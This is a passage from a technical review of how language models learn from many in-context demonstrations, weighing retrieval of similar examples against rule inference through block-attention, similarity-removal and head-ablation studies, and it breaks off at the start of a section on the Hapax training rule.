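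With blocks of 50 demonstrations, the 32,000-token Llama-2 kept 95% of its normal accuracy on Banking-77, and the other datasets needed blocks of a similar size. Bertsch and colleagues then held the block size fixed and added more blocks. Once blocks had about 10 demonstrations, accuracy rose steeply with the number of blocks, even though each demonstration had no more context than before. They took both results as support for the view that the gains come from retrieving similar examples rather than from learning a better boundary between labels.

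"Blocks of 50" makes the demonstrations sound more isolated than they were. The last one in a block could attend to 199 others, of which 49 were in its own block, 100 in the two before it and 50 in the first. Bertsch and colleagues compared several versions of the restriction on the 80,000-token model, with 500 Banking-77 demonstrations in blocks of 50:

| Blocks that a demonstration can attend to | Most other demonstrations it can attend to | Accuracy |
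|---|---|---|
| All earlier ones (normal attention) | 499 | 80.0% |
| Its own | 49 | 18.7% |
| Its own and the one before | 99 | 51.2% |
| Its own and the first | 99 | 62.2% |
| Its own, the first and the one before | 149 | 75.1% |
| Its own, the first and the two before | 199 | 77.5% |

Accuracy fell sharply when the blocks were fully isolated. The version in the last row, which Bertsch and colleagues used for their main results, recovers nearly all of the loss. But a count of the permitted pairs shows that, with 500 demonstrations, this version also keeps about 58% of the links in normal attention.

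Distant demonstrations can also influence each other indirectly. In one layer, a demonstration in block 6 can take in information from block 4, and in a later layer a demonstration in block 8 can take in that information from block 6. Over a few layers, information can pass along the whole prompt this way. The test therefore shows that the model can do without most direct attention between distant demonstrations, but it doesn't show that they have no influence on one another.

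The collapse with isolated blocks is also hard to interpret. Models tend to direct unused attention to the first tokens of a prompt, and blocking access to those tokens can disrupt a model whatever text they contain. This may be why access to the first block helped more than access to the previous one, though each adds 50 demonstrations.

Very small blocks lowered accuracy the most. With fewer than 10 demonstrations per block, accuracy was close to zero, and using many such blocks was often worse than using just one. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest weighted vote, in which each label needs only a summary of its own input and extra voters should help. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that demonstrations with so little context get poor representations. But lack of context can't be the full explanation, because with blocks of 9 a demonstration can attend to as many as 35 others, while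 in an ordinary 10-shot prompt, which doesn't fail like this, it can attend to at most 9. The unfamiliar attention pattern probably contributed.

Sorting the demonstrations by label gives cleaner evidence because it doesn't change the model's attention. On Clinic-150, with 1,169 demonstrations, grouping the examples by label lowered the 32,000-token model's accuracy by 25.7 points. The inputs, labels and pairings stayed the same, so a vote among independently summarised demonstrations would have given the same answers. Bertsch and colleagues infer that demonstrations need others with different labels nearby. A bias towards labels near the end of the prompt might also contribute, since the last several demonstrations in a sorted prompt share one label. But together, the sorting and small-block results most likely mean that the model has to process demonstrations in light of one another before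 it can use them well to answer the query.

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, observed this more directly, in much shorter prompts. They gave Google's Gemma-2 2B either 3 or 10 demonstrations of five simple tasks, such as naming a capital or capitalising a word. They replaced what one part of the prompt passed to another with activations from a prompt of random words, rather than blocking attention. When they did this to every link between demonstrations, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on naming capitals and capitalising words. Restoring links between inputs, or between outputs, brought the model back to at least 90% of its accuracy on all five tasks with 10 demonstrations. For most tasks, links between neighbouring demonstrations were enough.

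The argument from block attention to retrieval has a more basic gap. Even if demonstrations never interacted, the query could attend to all of them, and the model could combine them into a rule there. Suppose the demonstrations label the numbers 1, 2 and 6 "low" and the numbers 8, 9 and 10 "high". The averages of the two groups are 3 and 9, and a model that puts the boundary halfway between them will call anything above 6 "high". It can calculate both averages at the query, without any demonstration attending to another. If the query is 6.4, copying the label of the nearest demonstration, 6, gives "low", but the rule gives "high". A model can use either method under block attention, so high accuracy there doesn't show which one it uses.

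The experiment with a fixed block size has the same gap. Each added block makes a close match to the query more likely, but it also makes the averages more accurate. Bertsch and colleagues don't report a test that would separate these effects.

Bakalova and colleagues examined what the query takes from the demonstrations. They replaced the information passing from the demonstrations' outputs to the end of the prompt with information from another prompt for the same task, for example one with different countries and capitals but the same relation between them. The model remained accurate. When they instead used arbitrary inputs or outputs, with no consistent relation between them, accuracy largely collapsed. On these tasks, then, the end of the prompt receives information about the task rather than about particular words. But copying couldn't solve most of these tasks anyway. Bakalova and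 colleagues acknowledge that text classification may work differently, and cite evidence from Cho and colleagues for a circuit there that copies labels from similar inputs.

### Removing the most similar demonstrations

Another approach is to remove the similar demonstrations and see what happens. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, did this for a much wider range of tasks than Bertsch and colleagues had used. For every query, they made one prompt without the 10% of demonstrations most similar to it and another without the 10% least similar, with BM25 as the measure of similarity. The sample learning ratio compares the two scores:

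$$\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l} \frac{P_{\text{least}}^{(l)}}{P_{\text{most}}^{(l)}}$$

Here $P_{\text{least}}^{(l)}$ is the model's score without the least similar demonstrations, $P_{\text{most}}^{(l)}$ is its score without the most similar ones, and *l* runs over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. If a model scores 0.80 without the least similar demonstrations and 0.72 without the most similar, the ratio at that length is 0.80/0.72 = 1.11. A ratio well above 1 means the similar demonstrations matter more, while a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference which ones are missing.

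Across six models, the ratio was high for Banking-77, Clinic-150 and TREC with 50 labels, and somewhat lower for DialogRE, in which the model classifies relations between people in dialogue. It was also high for one reasoning task, geometric shapes, in which the model names the shape that a piece of code draws. Zou and colleagues point out that this task is close to classification. For mathematics, news summarisation and the other reasoning tasks, the ratio was near 1.

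Another possible explanation for the high ratios is that removing the most similar demonstrations hurts only because it leaves almost none with the right label. The longest prompts that Zou and colleagues used hold 5,386 Banking-77 demonstrations in 128,000 tokens, so a 64,000-token prompt holds about 2,700, or roughly 35 for each label. The most similar 10% are about 270 demonstrations, which could include nearly all of those with the right label.

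To control for missing labels, Zou and colleagues replaced the most similar demonstrations with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, instead of just removing them. They tested Llama-3.1 and Qwen2 models with prompts of up to 32,000 tokens. Performance dropped less than when the demonstrations were removed, so missing labels seem to account for some of the original effect. But classification tasks still had higher ratios than the others, and the same was true when a neural network measured similarity by meaning instead of shared words.

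This is decent evidence that similar demonstrations are especially useful for classification. They may help by making the relevant rule easier to infer, though, since a less similar example with the same label gives less information about where the label stops applying. Better-designed removal tests could change only how similar the demonstrations are while keeping the rule equally easy to infer.

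Zou and colleagues also tried prompts with only the most similar 10% of the demonstrations. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, two models with about 70 billion parameters did nearly as well with these as with the full prompt, and the difference disappeared at 64,000 tokens. Most of a long prompt is therefore unnecessary on these tasks, but 10% of the longer prompts is still hundreds of demonstrations, so this doesn't show that the models answer from one or two close matches.

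A ratio near 1 could mean that the model learns from all the demonstrations, but it also occurs when demonstrations hardly help. Zou and colleagues sorted the tasks into two groups, similar-sample learning and all-sample learning, and built a benchmark, ManyICLBench, from them. In the similar-sample group, Llama-3.1-70B's average score rose from 38.8 with 1,000 tokens of demonstrations to 78.5 with 64,000. In the all-sample group, it started at 53.3 and never exceeded 56.4. Even if removing the similar demonstrations had erased that improvement, the ratio would have been only 56.4/53.3, or about 1.06.

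Zou and colleagues tested where extra demonstrations help by comparing prompts that added new demonstrations with prompts of equal length that repeated the same few. For Llama-3.1-70B, the repeats worked just as well on ARC (school science questions), word sorting, and GPQA (graduate-level science questions) when the demonstrations had no explanations, so the near-1 ratios for these tasks are not evidence that the model learns from the whole prompt. New demonstrations beat repeats on mathematics, summarisation, and GPQA when the demonstrations included explanations. These tasks are more of a problem for the retrieval explanation, because the model gains from additional demonstrations even though their similarity to the query hardly matters.

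The large many-shot gains in these experiments occur mostly in classification with many labels, where the evidence for retrieval is strongest. Bertsch and colleagues saw the same contrast with their one summarisation dataset, where more demonstrations also helped but choosing them by similarity sometimes did worse than choosing at random.

### Reasoning tasks

Demonstrations for a mathematics problem often include a worked solution, or chain of thought, as well as the answer. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested prompts with up to 128 such demonstrations and found that the lessons from classification didn't apply. Models without special training in reasoning often gained nothing from more demonstrations, and some got worse. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, improved. On geometry problems, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 66.2%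 with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, with all of that gain coming after the 64th.

Chung and colleagues then tested the retrieval explanation. For each query, they ranked the training questions by similarity of meaning and built one prompt from the most similar and another from the least similar. Averaged over five models, the most similar demonstrations were consistently better on Banking-77. But they were consistently worse than the least similar or the original, unselected ones on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. This held for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

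The paper gives an example of how a similar question can mislead. The query describes a right-angled triangle with shorter sides of 60 and 80. A perpendicular from the right angle divides the longest side into two segments, and the query asks for the length of one of them. One solution finds the longest side with Pythagoras' theorem, gets the height from the area, and arrives at 64. The retrieved demonstration also describes right-angled triangles and asks for a length, but its triangles have 60-degree angles, so its solution only halves a side twice, which doesn't help with the query.

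Chung and colleagues compared only the questions, so a model might still retrieve demonstrations that share the query's method of solution. To do that, it would have to recognise which method the query needs, which is a large part of solving it. Copying the retrieved answer, 6 in this example, would still not be enough, because even a demonstration with the right method would have different numbers. The model would have to apply the method to the query's own numbers.

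To see whether models use the worked solutions, Chung and colleagues kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with the one from the first demonstration. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference on geometry. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B from 67.0% to 65.8%. They call this direct evidence that the models absorb procedures from the demonstrations. The evidence seems weak for Qwen3-8B, which improved by 9.4 points between 16 and 128 demonstrations with the proper solutions and by 8.1 points with the wrong ones. Reordering the demonstrations alone could shift its accuracy on number theory by more than that 1.3-point difference. For Qwen3-14B, about half of the gain depended on the proper solutions.

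The correctness of the demonstrations mattered surprisingly little. Llama-3.1-8B solved 23.6% of geometry problems with 16 solutions from the dataset, and 35.6% with 16 solutions it had written itself that ended in wrong answers. With 90 demonstrations, it solved 32.8% and 36.1%. A model that gained by copying answers should have done worse with the wrong ones. Chung and colleagues think that models can follow their own solutions more easily. The benefit may also come from a familiar style or format, in which case the model learns little about geometry from these demonstrations.

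Accuracy on reasoning tasks also varied more across five random orderings as the number of demonstrations increased, the opposite of what happened in classification. A weighted vote can't explain this increase. Chung and colleagues developed a way to order demonstrations so that each leads smoothly to the next. With 64 geometry demonstrations, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 75.4% to 80.8%, but with 128 the improvement was only 0.2 points.

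## Does disabling induction heads remove the gains?

The experiments with long prompts measured only the models' answers, and many of the results fit both explanations. Disabling attention heads is a more direct test, because if the retrieval explanation is right, the gain should vanish without the induction heads.

Two studies that removed induction heads reached opposite conclusions. Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads that made up 1% of a model's heads could eliminate most of the gain. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads did little more harm than removing random heads, as long as another group of heads that carry information about the task stayed in place.

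### Removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores

Earlier work gave some support to the idea that induction heads matter for few-shot tasks in large models. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimated how much each of the 4,608 heads in OPT-66B contributed to 14 tasks. They could remove about 70% of the heads, starting with the least important, before average accuracy changed much. Removing the least important 20% left most of the model's total prefix-matching score intact, so those heads were mostly not induction heads. But they didn't disable the induction heads as a group, and a head that scores highly on prefix matching can be important for some other reason.

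Crosbie and Shutova disabled induction heads in Llama-3-8B and in InternLM2-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 10 or 31 heads.

The main tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In one, a sequence of four letters gets the label "Foo" if it repeats a pair, as in "P L P L", and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". A harder version of the second task adds two labels, one for furniture with an animal and one for fruit with a profession. Without demonstrations, accuracy on the two-label tasks was about 50%, the chance level.

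| Model and task | All heads | Without top 1% | Without random 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, letter repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, letter repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
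| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

The four-label prompts had 20 demonstrations and the others had 10. On letter repetition, the demonstrations raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy about 41 points above chance. Removing ten induction heads eliminated roughly three-quarters of that gain, while removing ten random heads eliminated about an eighth.

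Exact matching couldn't have solved the two-label word task. Crosbie and Shutova excluded demonstrations such as "mango monkey" when the query was "mango shark", so the model had to treat different fruits as similar to each other, and different animals likewise. If induction heads are responsible for the gain on this task, they must match on something looser than identical words.

The letter tasks may be flawed because the sequences themselves contain repeats. An induction head at the second "P" of "P L P L" would attend to the first "L", and the model might detect the repetition this way. If so, removing the head would stop the model from detecting the pattern, whether it would have gone on to copy a label or apply a rule.

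On the letter tasks, attention knockout suggests that disabling induction heads lowers accuracy mainly by removing information about the other demonstrations, probably their labels. Crosbie and Shutova blocked the induction pattern only at labels, line breaks and colons, so the heads could still compare letters within a sequence. With this restriction on the top 1% of heads, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on letter repetition fell to 65.3%, not far from the 59.7% it scored with those heads disabled.

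But the knockout doesn't show that the heads pick out similar demonstrations. At the final colon, it blocks attention to the tokens that followed earlier colons, which are the labels of all the demonstrations, whether or not their inputs resemble the query. It would disrupt a head that collected all the labels to help infer a rule just as much. Crosbie and Shutova found that, at the final colon of one two-label word prompt, the highest-scoring head in Llama-3-8B attended mainly to labels, especially the correct one. They add that such patterns were not universal.

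In InternLM2-20B, the knockout often hurt performance more than removing the heads did. On letter repetition, accuracy was 61.2% with the knockout applied to the top 3% of heads and 72.5% with those heads removed. Crosbie and Shutova take this to mean that the heads depend on the induction pattern. Another possible reason is that a head under knockout must attend to something else and may pass on misleading information, whereas removal replaces the head's output with an average.

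The results on ordinary language tasks are less dramatic. Crosbie and Shutova used seven classification datasets and measured the gain from ten demonstrations before and after removing heads. The clearest case is SUBJ, where the model decides whether a sentence expresses an opinion. Demonstrations raised Llama-3-8B's score from 52.6% to 74.7%. With the top 1% of induction heads removed, they raised it from 52.7% to 60.7%, a 64% smaller gain. Removing random heads reduced the gain by 12%. Some of the other percentages are based on tiny gains. On the SST-2 film reviews, removing induction heads reduced the gain by 113%, but the original gain was only 2.2 points.

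Crosbie and Shutova made SST-2 a better test by replacing the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn from the prompt what each label meant. Removing the top 1% of induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 94% to about 71%, while removing random heads lowered it by one point. Removing the same share of induction heads from InternLM2-20B lowered its accuracy by less than a point on SST-2, but from 80.1% to 61.7% on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Induction heads seem to matter most when a model has to use the pairing of inputs and labels, but how much they matter varies with the model and the dataset.

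### Function vectors

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with heads that contribute to a function vector (FV). Adding an FV to a model's activations makes the model perform a task even when the prompt has no useful demonstrations. Todd and colleagues discovered these vectors at about the same time as Hendel, Geva and Globerson (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, 2023).

To find the heads that matter, Yin and Steinhardt use Todd and colleagues' patching method on prompts with shuffled outputs, such as "hot: slow, up: cold, fast: down, big:". The FV score of a head *a* is the rise in the probability of the correct answer when the head's average output from proper prompts replaces its output on the shuffled one:

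$$S_{\text{FV}}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is the head's average output for task *t*, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer *y*. The final score is an average over many prompts and tasks.

The function vector for a task is the sum of these averages over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of top-scoring heads:

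$$\text{FV}_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}$$

Yin and Steinhardt used the top 2% of heads and added the vector to the model's activations a third of the way through its layers, again on prompts with shuffled outputs. In all of their 12 models except Pythia-2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy that the model had with proper demonstrations, averaged over 40 tasks.

This is positive evidence for task inference that ablation can't provide. A model can fail after an ablation simply because the ablation broke something, but damage wouldn't make it start giving correct answers. Averaging leaves little in the vector about any one pair, such as "big" and "small", so the model has to combine "big" from the query with something in the vector that the prompts had in common. The weighted vote can't produce "small" if the word appears nowhere in the prompt.

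The evidence is weaker for classification. When every prompt for a task uses the labels "positive" and "negative", the average output can encode those labels, and adding this vector may help only by making the model more likely to produce one of them. Shuffled prompts also still show the format and the kind of answer required, so the vector doesn't have to supply that information.

### Sparing the function-vector heads

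Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They measured FV scores on 26 tasks and the effects of ablation on 19 others, so that they didn't select heads on the tasks used to test ablation.

They first checked whether induction heads and FV heads are different heads. In seven models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. In the other five, the overlap between the two top groups was 5% to 15%. FV heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top FV heads had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile, and the top induction heads had similarly high FV scores.

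This correlation makes a simple ablation misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, but less than when they removed heads by FV score. The induction and FV ablations had more similar effects as the researchers removed more heads, up to 20% of the model's total, and by then the two sets of removed heads had begun to overlap.

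They therefore repeated the experiment "with exclusion". When removing induction heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by FV score, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads had about the same effect as removing random heads. Removing the remaining FV heads still greatly reduced accuracy, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either type had a similar effect.

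Yin and Steinhardt conclude from this that few-shot learning depends mainly on FV heads, and that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads acting as both induction and FV heads. If induction heads in earlier layers were essential for supplying the FV heads with information, removing them should have hurt accuracy even with the FV heads in place.

But the comparison favours FV heads. They are selected for how much they help with few-shot tasks, so removing them would be expected to harm few-shot accuracy. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this problem, but the two sets contain similar tasks. Also, the heads with the highest induction scores may not be the ones that match similar demonstrations in a real prompt. A fairer test of retrieval would select heads by how they match demonstrations, for instance by class.

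The heads that Yin and Steinhardt spared also had fairly high induction scores, so the model retained some capacity for induction. Their result is good evidence that the heads best at literal copying aren't essential for these tasks, but weaker evidence that the model can do without induction of any kind.

### Why the two studies disagree

Two of the reasons Yin and Steinhardt give for disagreements in this field don't explain why their results differ from Crosbie and Shutova's. The first is the choice of measure. It matters when comparing Yin and Steinhardt's work with that of Olsson and colleagues, because token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on FV heads in models with over 345 million parameters. But Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy, as Yin and Steinhardt did. The second is model size. Induction heads mattered less as models grew in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments,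 so we would expect them to matter even less in Crosbie and Shutova's two models, which are larger than any Yin and Steinhardt tested.

Heads that act as both induction heads and FV heads are a more likely explanation. Crosbie and Shutova didn't spare FV heads, so the ten heads they removed from Llama-3-8B may have included some. But this may not be enough to explain such a large effect. If Llama-3-8B resembles Yin and Steinhardt's models, only one or two of the ten, and quite possibly none, would be in the top 2% by FV score. In the seven models with no overlap, sparing the top FV heads makes no difference until an experimenter removes more than 2% of heads. Induction heads just below the FV cut-off might still contribute, and a single important head might account for much of the effect.

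The difference in tasks seems more important to me than the overlap does to explain the results.

 

In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the answer was always a label that appeared in the prompt, so a model could get it right by copying from a suitable demonstration. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's 45 tasks, 32 of which they list as abstractive, ask for something else, such as a capital, a translation or a plural. The extractive tasks mostly ask the model to pick a word out of the query, so copying an earlier output would give the wrong answer there too. Only a few tasks, such as sentiment classification, have labels that a model could usefully copy.

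An average over such tasks can't show much about retrieval in tasks where it is possible. Induction heads could be essential for learning what "Foo" and "Bar" mean but irrelevant to naming capitals, in which case both studies' conclusions would be correct for their own tasks. To test this, researchers would need to run Crosbie and Shutova's tasks on Llama-3-8B with the induction heads disabled and the FV heads left intact.

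The model's architecture may matter too. Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B share the basic design of the original Llama. Yin and Steinhardt tested only one Llama model, and it had unusually low FV scores, which they suggest may come from its architecture. Removing FV heads still hurt its performance more than removing induction heads.

There is direct evidence that how a model is built affects how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, from October 2026, compares an ordinary model, a grown model and a looped model, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. The ordinary model has 36 layers and 3 billion parameters. The grown model started with four layers and reached 36 by repeatedly copying a block of four. The looped model has 28 layers but runs eight of them twice.

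The experimenters ablated induction heads using Yin and Steinhardt's method, sparing the top FV heads. As they removed a larger share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, this may be because copying layers also copies their induction heads. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. In all three models, removing FV heads still hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, so these training methods change how much induction heads contribute but don't make them the main contributors.

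### Recognising the permitted labels

To classify a review correctly, a model has to answer with one of the labels in the prompt, and it has to choose the right one. Induction heads might help with either. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) measured the two contributions separately in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They call answering with one of the labels "task recognition". This means only recognising the set of labels, which is narrower than identifying a task known from training.

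Their measures use the fact that every word in a model's vocabulary has a vector, and that a word's score rises as the model's final activation lines up with that vector. For a head with output *a*, the label-set score is the length of the part of *a* that lies in the space spanned by the label vectors:

$$\text{label-set score} = \lVert P a \rVert$$

where *P* projects onto that space. The label-choice score measures how far the head favours the correct label $y^*$ over each wrong label $y'$:

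$$\text{label-choice score} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

where $u_y$ is the vector for label *y*. Suppose there are two labels whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. A head that adds three units of each gets a label-set score of about 4.2 and a label-choice score of 0. A head that adds half a unit of the correct label and subtracts half a unit of the wrong one scores about 0.7 and 1.4.

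Yang and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on seven classification datasets. In Llama-3-8B, their main example, the top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, at around the top 20% of all heads for the label set but only around the middle for label choice. When they removed the top 3% of label-set heads, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy fell with it. Removing the top label-choice heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but left most answers valid. The effects of removing induction heads were much closer to those of removing label-set heads.

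On these datasets, then, induction heads seem mainly to supply the set of allowed answers. The literal induction circuit could do this, because the final colon matches every earlier colon and the circuit copies what came after them. This copying doesn't depend on the inputs, so it isn't retrieval of similar demonstrations.

The label-set finding can't explain Crosbie and Shutova's results, though, even where they used the same model. They compared only the permitted labels and took the most probable, so accuracy wouldn't fall just because the model had become more likely to output other words. This may be why Llama-3-8B still scored 93.7% on SST-2 with the usual labels after losing the top 3% of its induction heads. The large drops in accuracy with "Foo" and "Bar" must come from choosing the wrong label. Induction heads therefore probably also help a model choose between labels when it can't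 rely on what it learned about them in training.

Yang and colleagues also added the outputs of different heads to prompts without demonstrations. On classification tasks, the outputs of label-set heads raised accuracy to about the few-shot level, while those of label-choice heads helped less. This supports the worry that a vector that restores classification accuracy may carry little more than the permitted labels. When the task was to write a positive or negative film review, the outputs of label-choice heads worked better.

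Their paper cites Yin and Steinhardt as finding that induction heads "overlap strongly" with FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction and FV scores were correlated, but that there was little overlap between the top induction heads and the top FV heads.

### Heads that change role during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and FV heads only after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high FV scores had started with high induction scores, which declined as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a change in the other direction.

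They suggest that induction heads are an early version of FV heads, and that a model replaces its induction heads once it has learned something more effective. This fits the finding that few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared and continued to improve long afterwards. However, some FV heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary stage for every FV head.

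Alternatively, the heads might keep doing induction while also taking on another function. Their attention on repeated random tokens would then become less regular, which would lower their induction scores even if they still copied in ordinary text. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because removing FV heads without high induction scores still does a lot of harm to in-context learning. But those heads may never have done induction, so the result is weak evidence about what the former induction heads now do.

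Observing heads during training can't establish whether models need induction heads to develop FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing this by removing induction heads during training, and Şahin and colleagues ran a related experiment that discouraged copying.

### Tracing a walk on a graph

Induction seems to be nearly enough for at least one in-context task. Park and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid. They gave models a long random walk in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The models never received the grid itself, but they learned to predict valid next words. Their internal representations of the words also came to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words close together. Park and colleagues concluded that this reorganisation lets the models do the task.

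*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog-track post at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, offers a simpler explanation. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, "bird" is a neighbour of "apple" and a valid next word whenever "apple" comes up again, so a model can succeed by copying. The grid allows 48 different steps, so a 1,000-word walk takes each one about 20 times on average, leaving little for a model to infer.

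Llama-3.1-8B assigned a probability of about 0.90 to valid next words after roughly 1,000 words. Removing the top 4 induction heads reduced this to about 0.60, and removing the top 32 reduced it to about 0.40. Removing 32 random heads left it at about 0.85. Removing previous-token heads, which supply the record that induction heads match against, had an even larger effect. The probability fell below 0.60 with the top 2 removed and to about 0.30 with 32 removed. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for induction heads on synthetic sequences.

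The ablations also separate the task from the grid-like representations. With the top 32 induction heads removed, the grid was still visible in the representations, although the model had become much worse at the task. So the representations alone aren't enough for good performance. Removing previous-token heads did destroy the grid pattern, which suggests where it comes from. These heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which in this task is always a neighbour. The post imitates this with random vectors $e_i$, adding to each one the average of its neighbours:

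$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word *i*. A single round of mixing was enough to make the grid appear. A representation can thus reflect the structure of a task without being what the model uses to solve it. Function vectors pass a harder test, since adding them changes the model's answers.

The ablations don't quite support the claim, in the abstract of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, that induction circuits fully explain performance on this task. With 32 induction heads ablated, the model still put 0.40 of its probability on valid next words, whereas spreading probability evenly over the 16 words in use would put about 0.2 on them. Accuracy also kept rising with the length of the walk. Weaker induction heads may account for the remaining performance, or some other mechanism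 may contribute. The ablation also didn't exclude FV heads, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from heads that act as both induction and FV heads.

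## Does in-context learning develop when training discourages copying?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that even if a finished model needs its induction heads, their formation may not have caused in-context learning to develop. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that many FV heads began as induction heads. If so, a model might need induction heads during training to become able to learn few-shot tasks, yet lose little of that ability when an experimenter removes the ones that remain at the end. Conversely, a model that relies on induction heads for some task might have learned it another way if they had never formed. To find out, researchers have to change the training.

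The first experiments of this kind used small models and artificial data. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held chosen activations fixed throughout training and identified three parts of the circuit that have to develop before induction heads can form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a minimal model to give the label that had followed an item earlier in the sequence, and found that the model's loss dropped because an induction head formed. But copying is the obvious solution to that task. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025), a model trained on copying developed clear induction heads, while one trained on linear regression had none. So induction heads form when copying helps the model predict its training data. Copying helps predict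 natural text, but so do many other abilities, and these experiments don't show whether those abilities depend on copying.

### The Hapax rule

Şahin and colleagues trained language models on natural text but took away the reward for copying. They named the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, a linguist's term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Normally, every token in a passage contributes to the loss that training reduces. Hapax leaves out any token that an induction head could have copied correctly. The omitted positions are

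$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } 1 < i < j \,\}$$

In words, the loss skips a token if the same token has already followed the same predecessor in the passage. Training then minimises the average loss over the remaining positions $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hapax}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{U}} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Take the sequence "the cat saw the dog and the cat saw me", with one token per word.

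| Position | Token | What followed the previous token earlier | Does it count in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cat | nothing yet | yes |
| 3 | saw | nothing yet | yes |
| 4 | the | nothing yet | yes |
| 5 | dog | "cat" | yes |
| 6 | and | nothing yet | yes |
| 7 | the | nothing yet | yes |
| 8 | cat | "cat", "dog" | no |
| 9 | saw | "saw" | no |
| 10 | me | "the" | yes |

The repeated "the" at positions 4 and 7 still counts toward the training loss, because the pairs "saw the" and "and the" had not appeared earlier in the text. The omitted tokens stay in the text, so the model can still use them to predict later tokens.

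At positions 5 and 10, an induction head would wrongly predict "cat" and "the", and these positions do count. This happens throughout training because the rule removes every position where exact copying would succeed and keeps those where it fails. Hapax therefore stops rewarding copying and also penalises it. A model trained this way may learn to avoid words it has already seen, which affects how to interpret several of the results.

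Şahin and colleagues chose this method after more direct ones had failed. They first penalized the attention pattern of induction heads on the training text. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual place. In a 160-million-parameter model, they also tried resetting any head whose score rose above 0.3, but the model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. The pressure to copy evidently comes from the text, and a low prefix-matching score doesn't guarantee that a model can't copy.

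### How much copying remained

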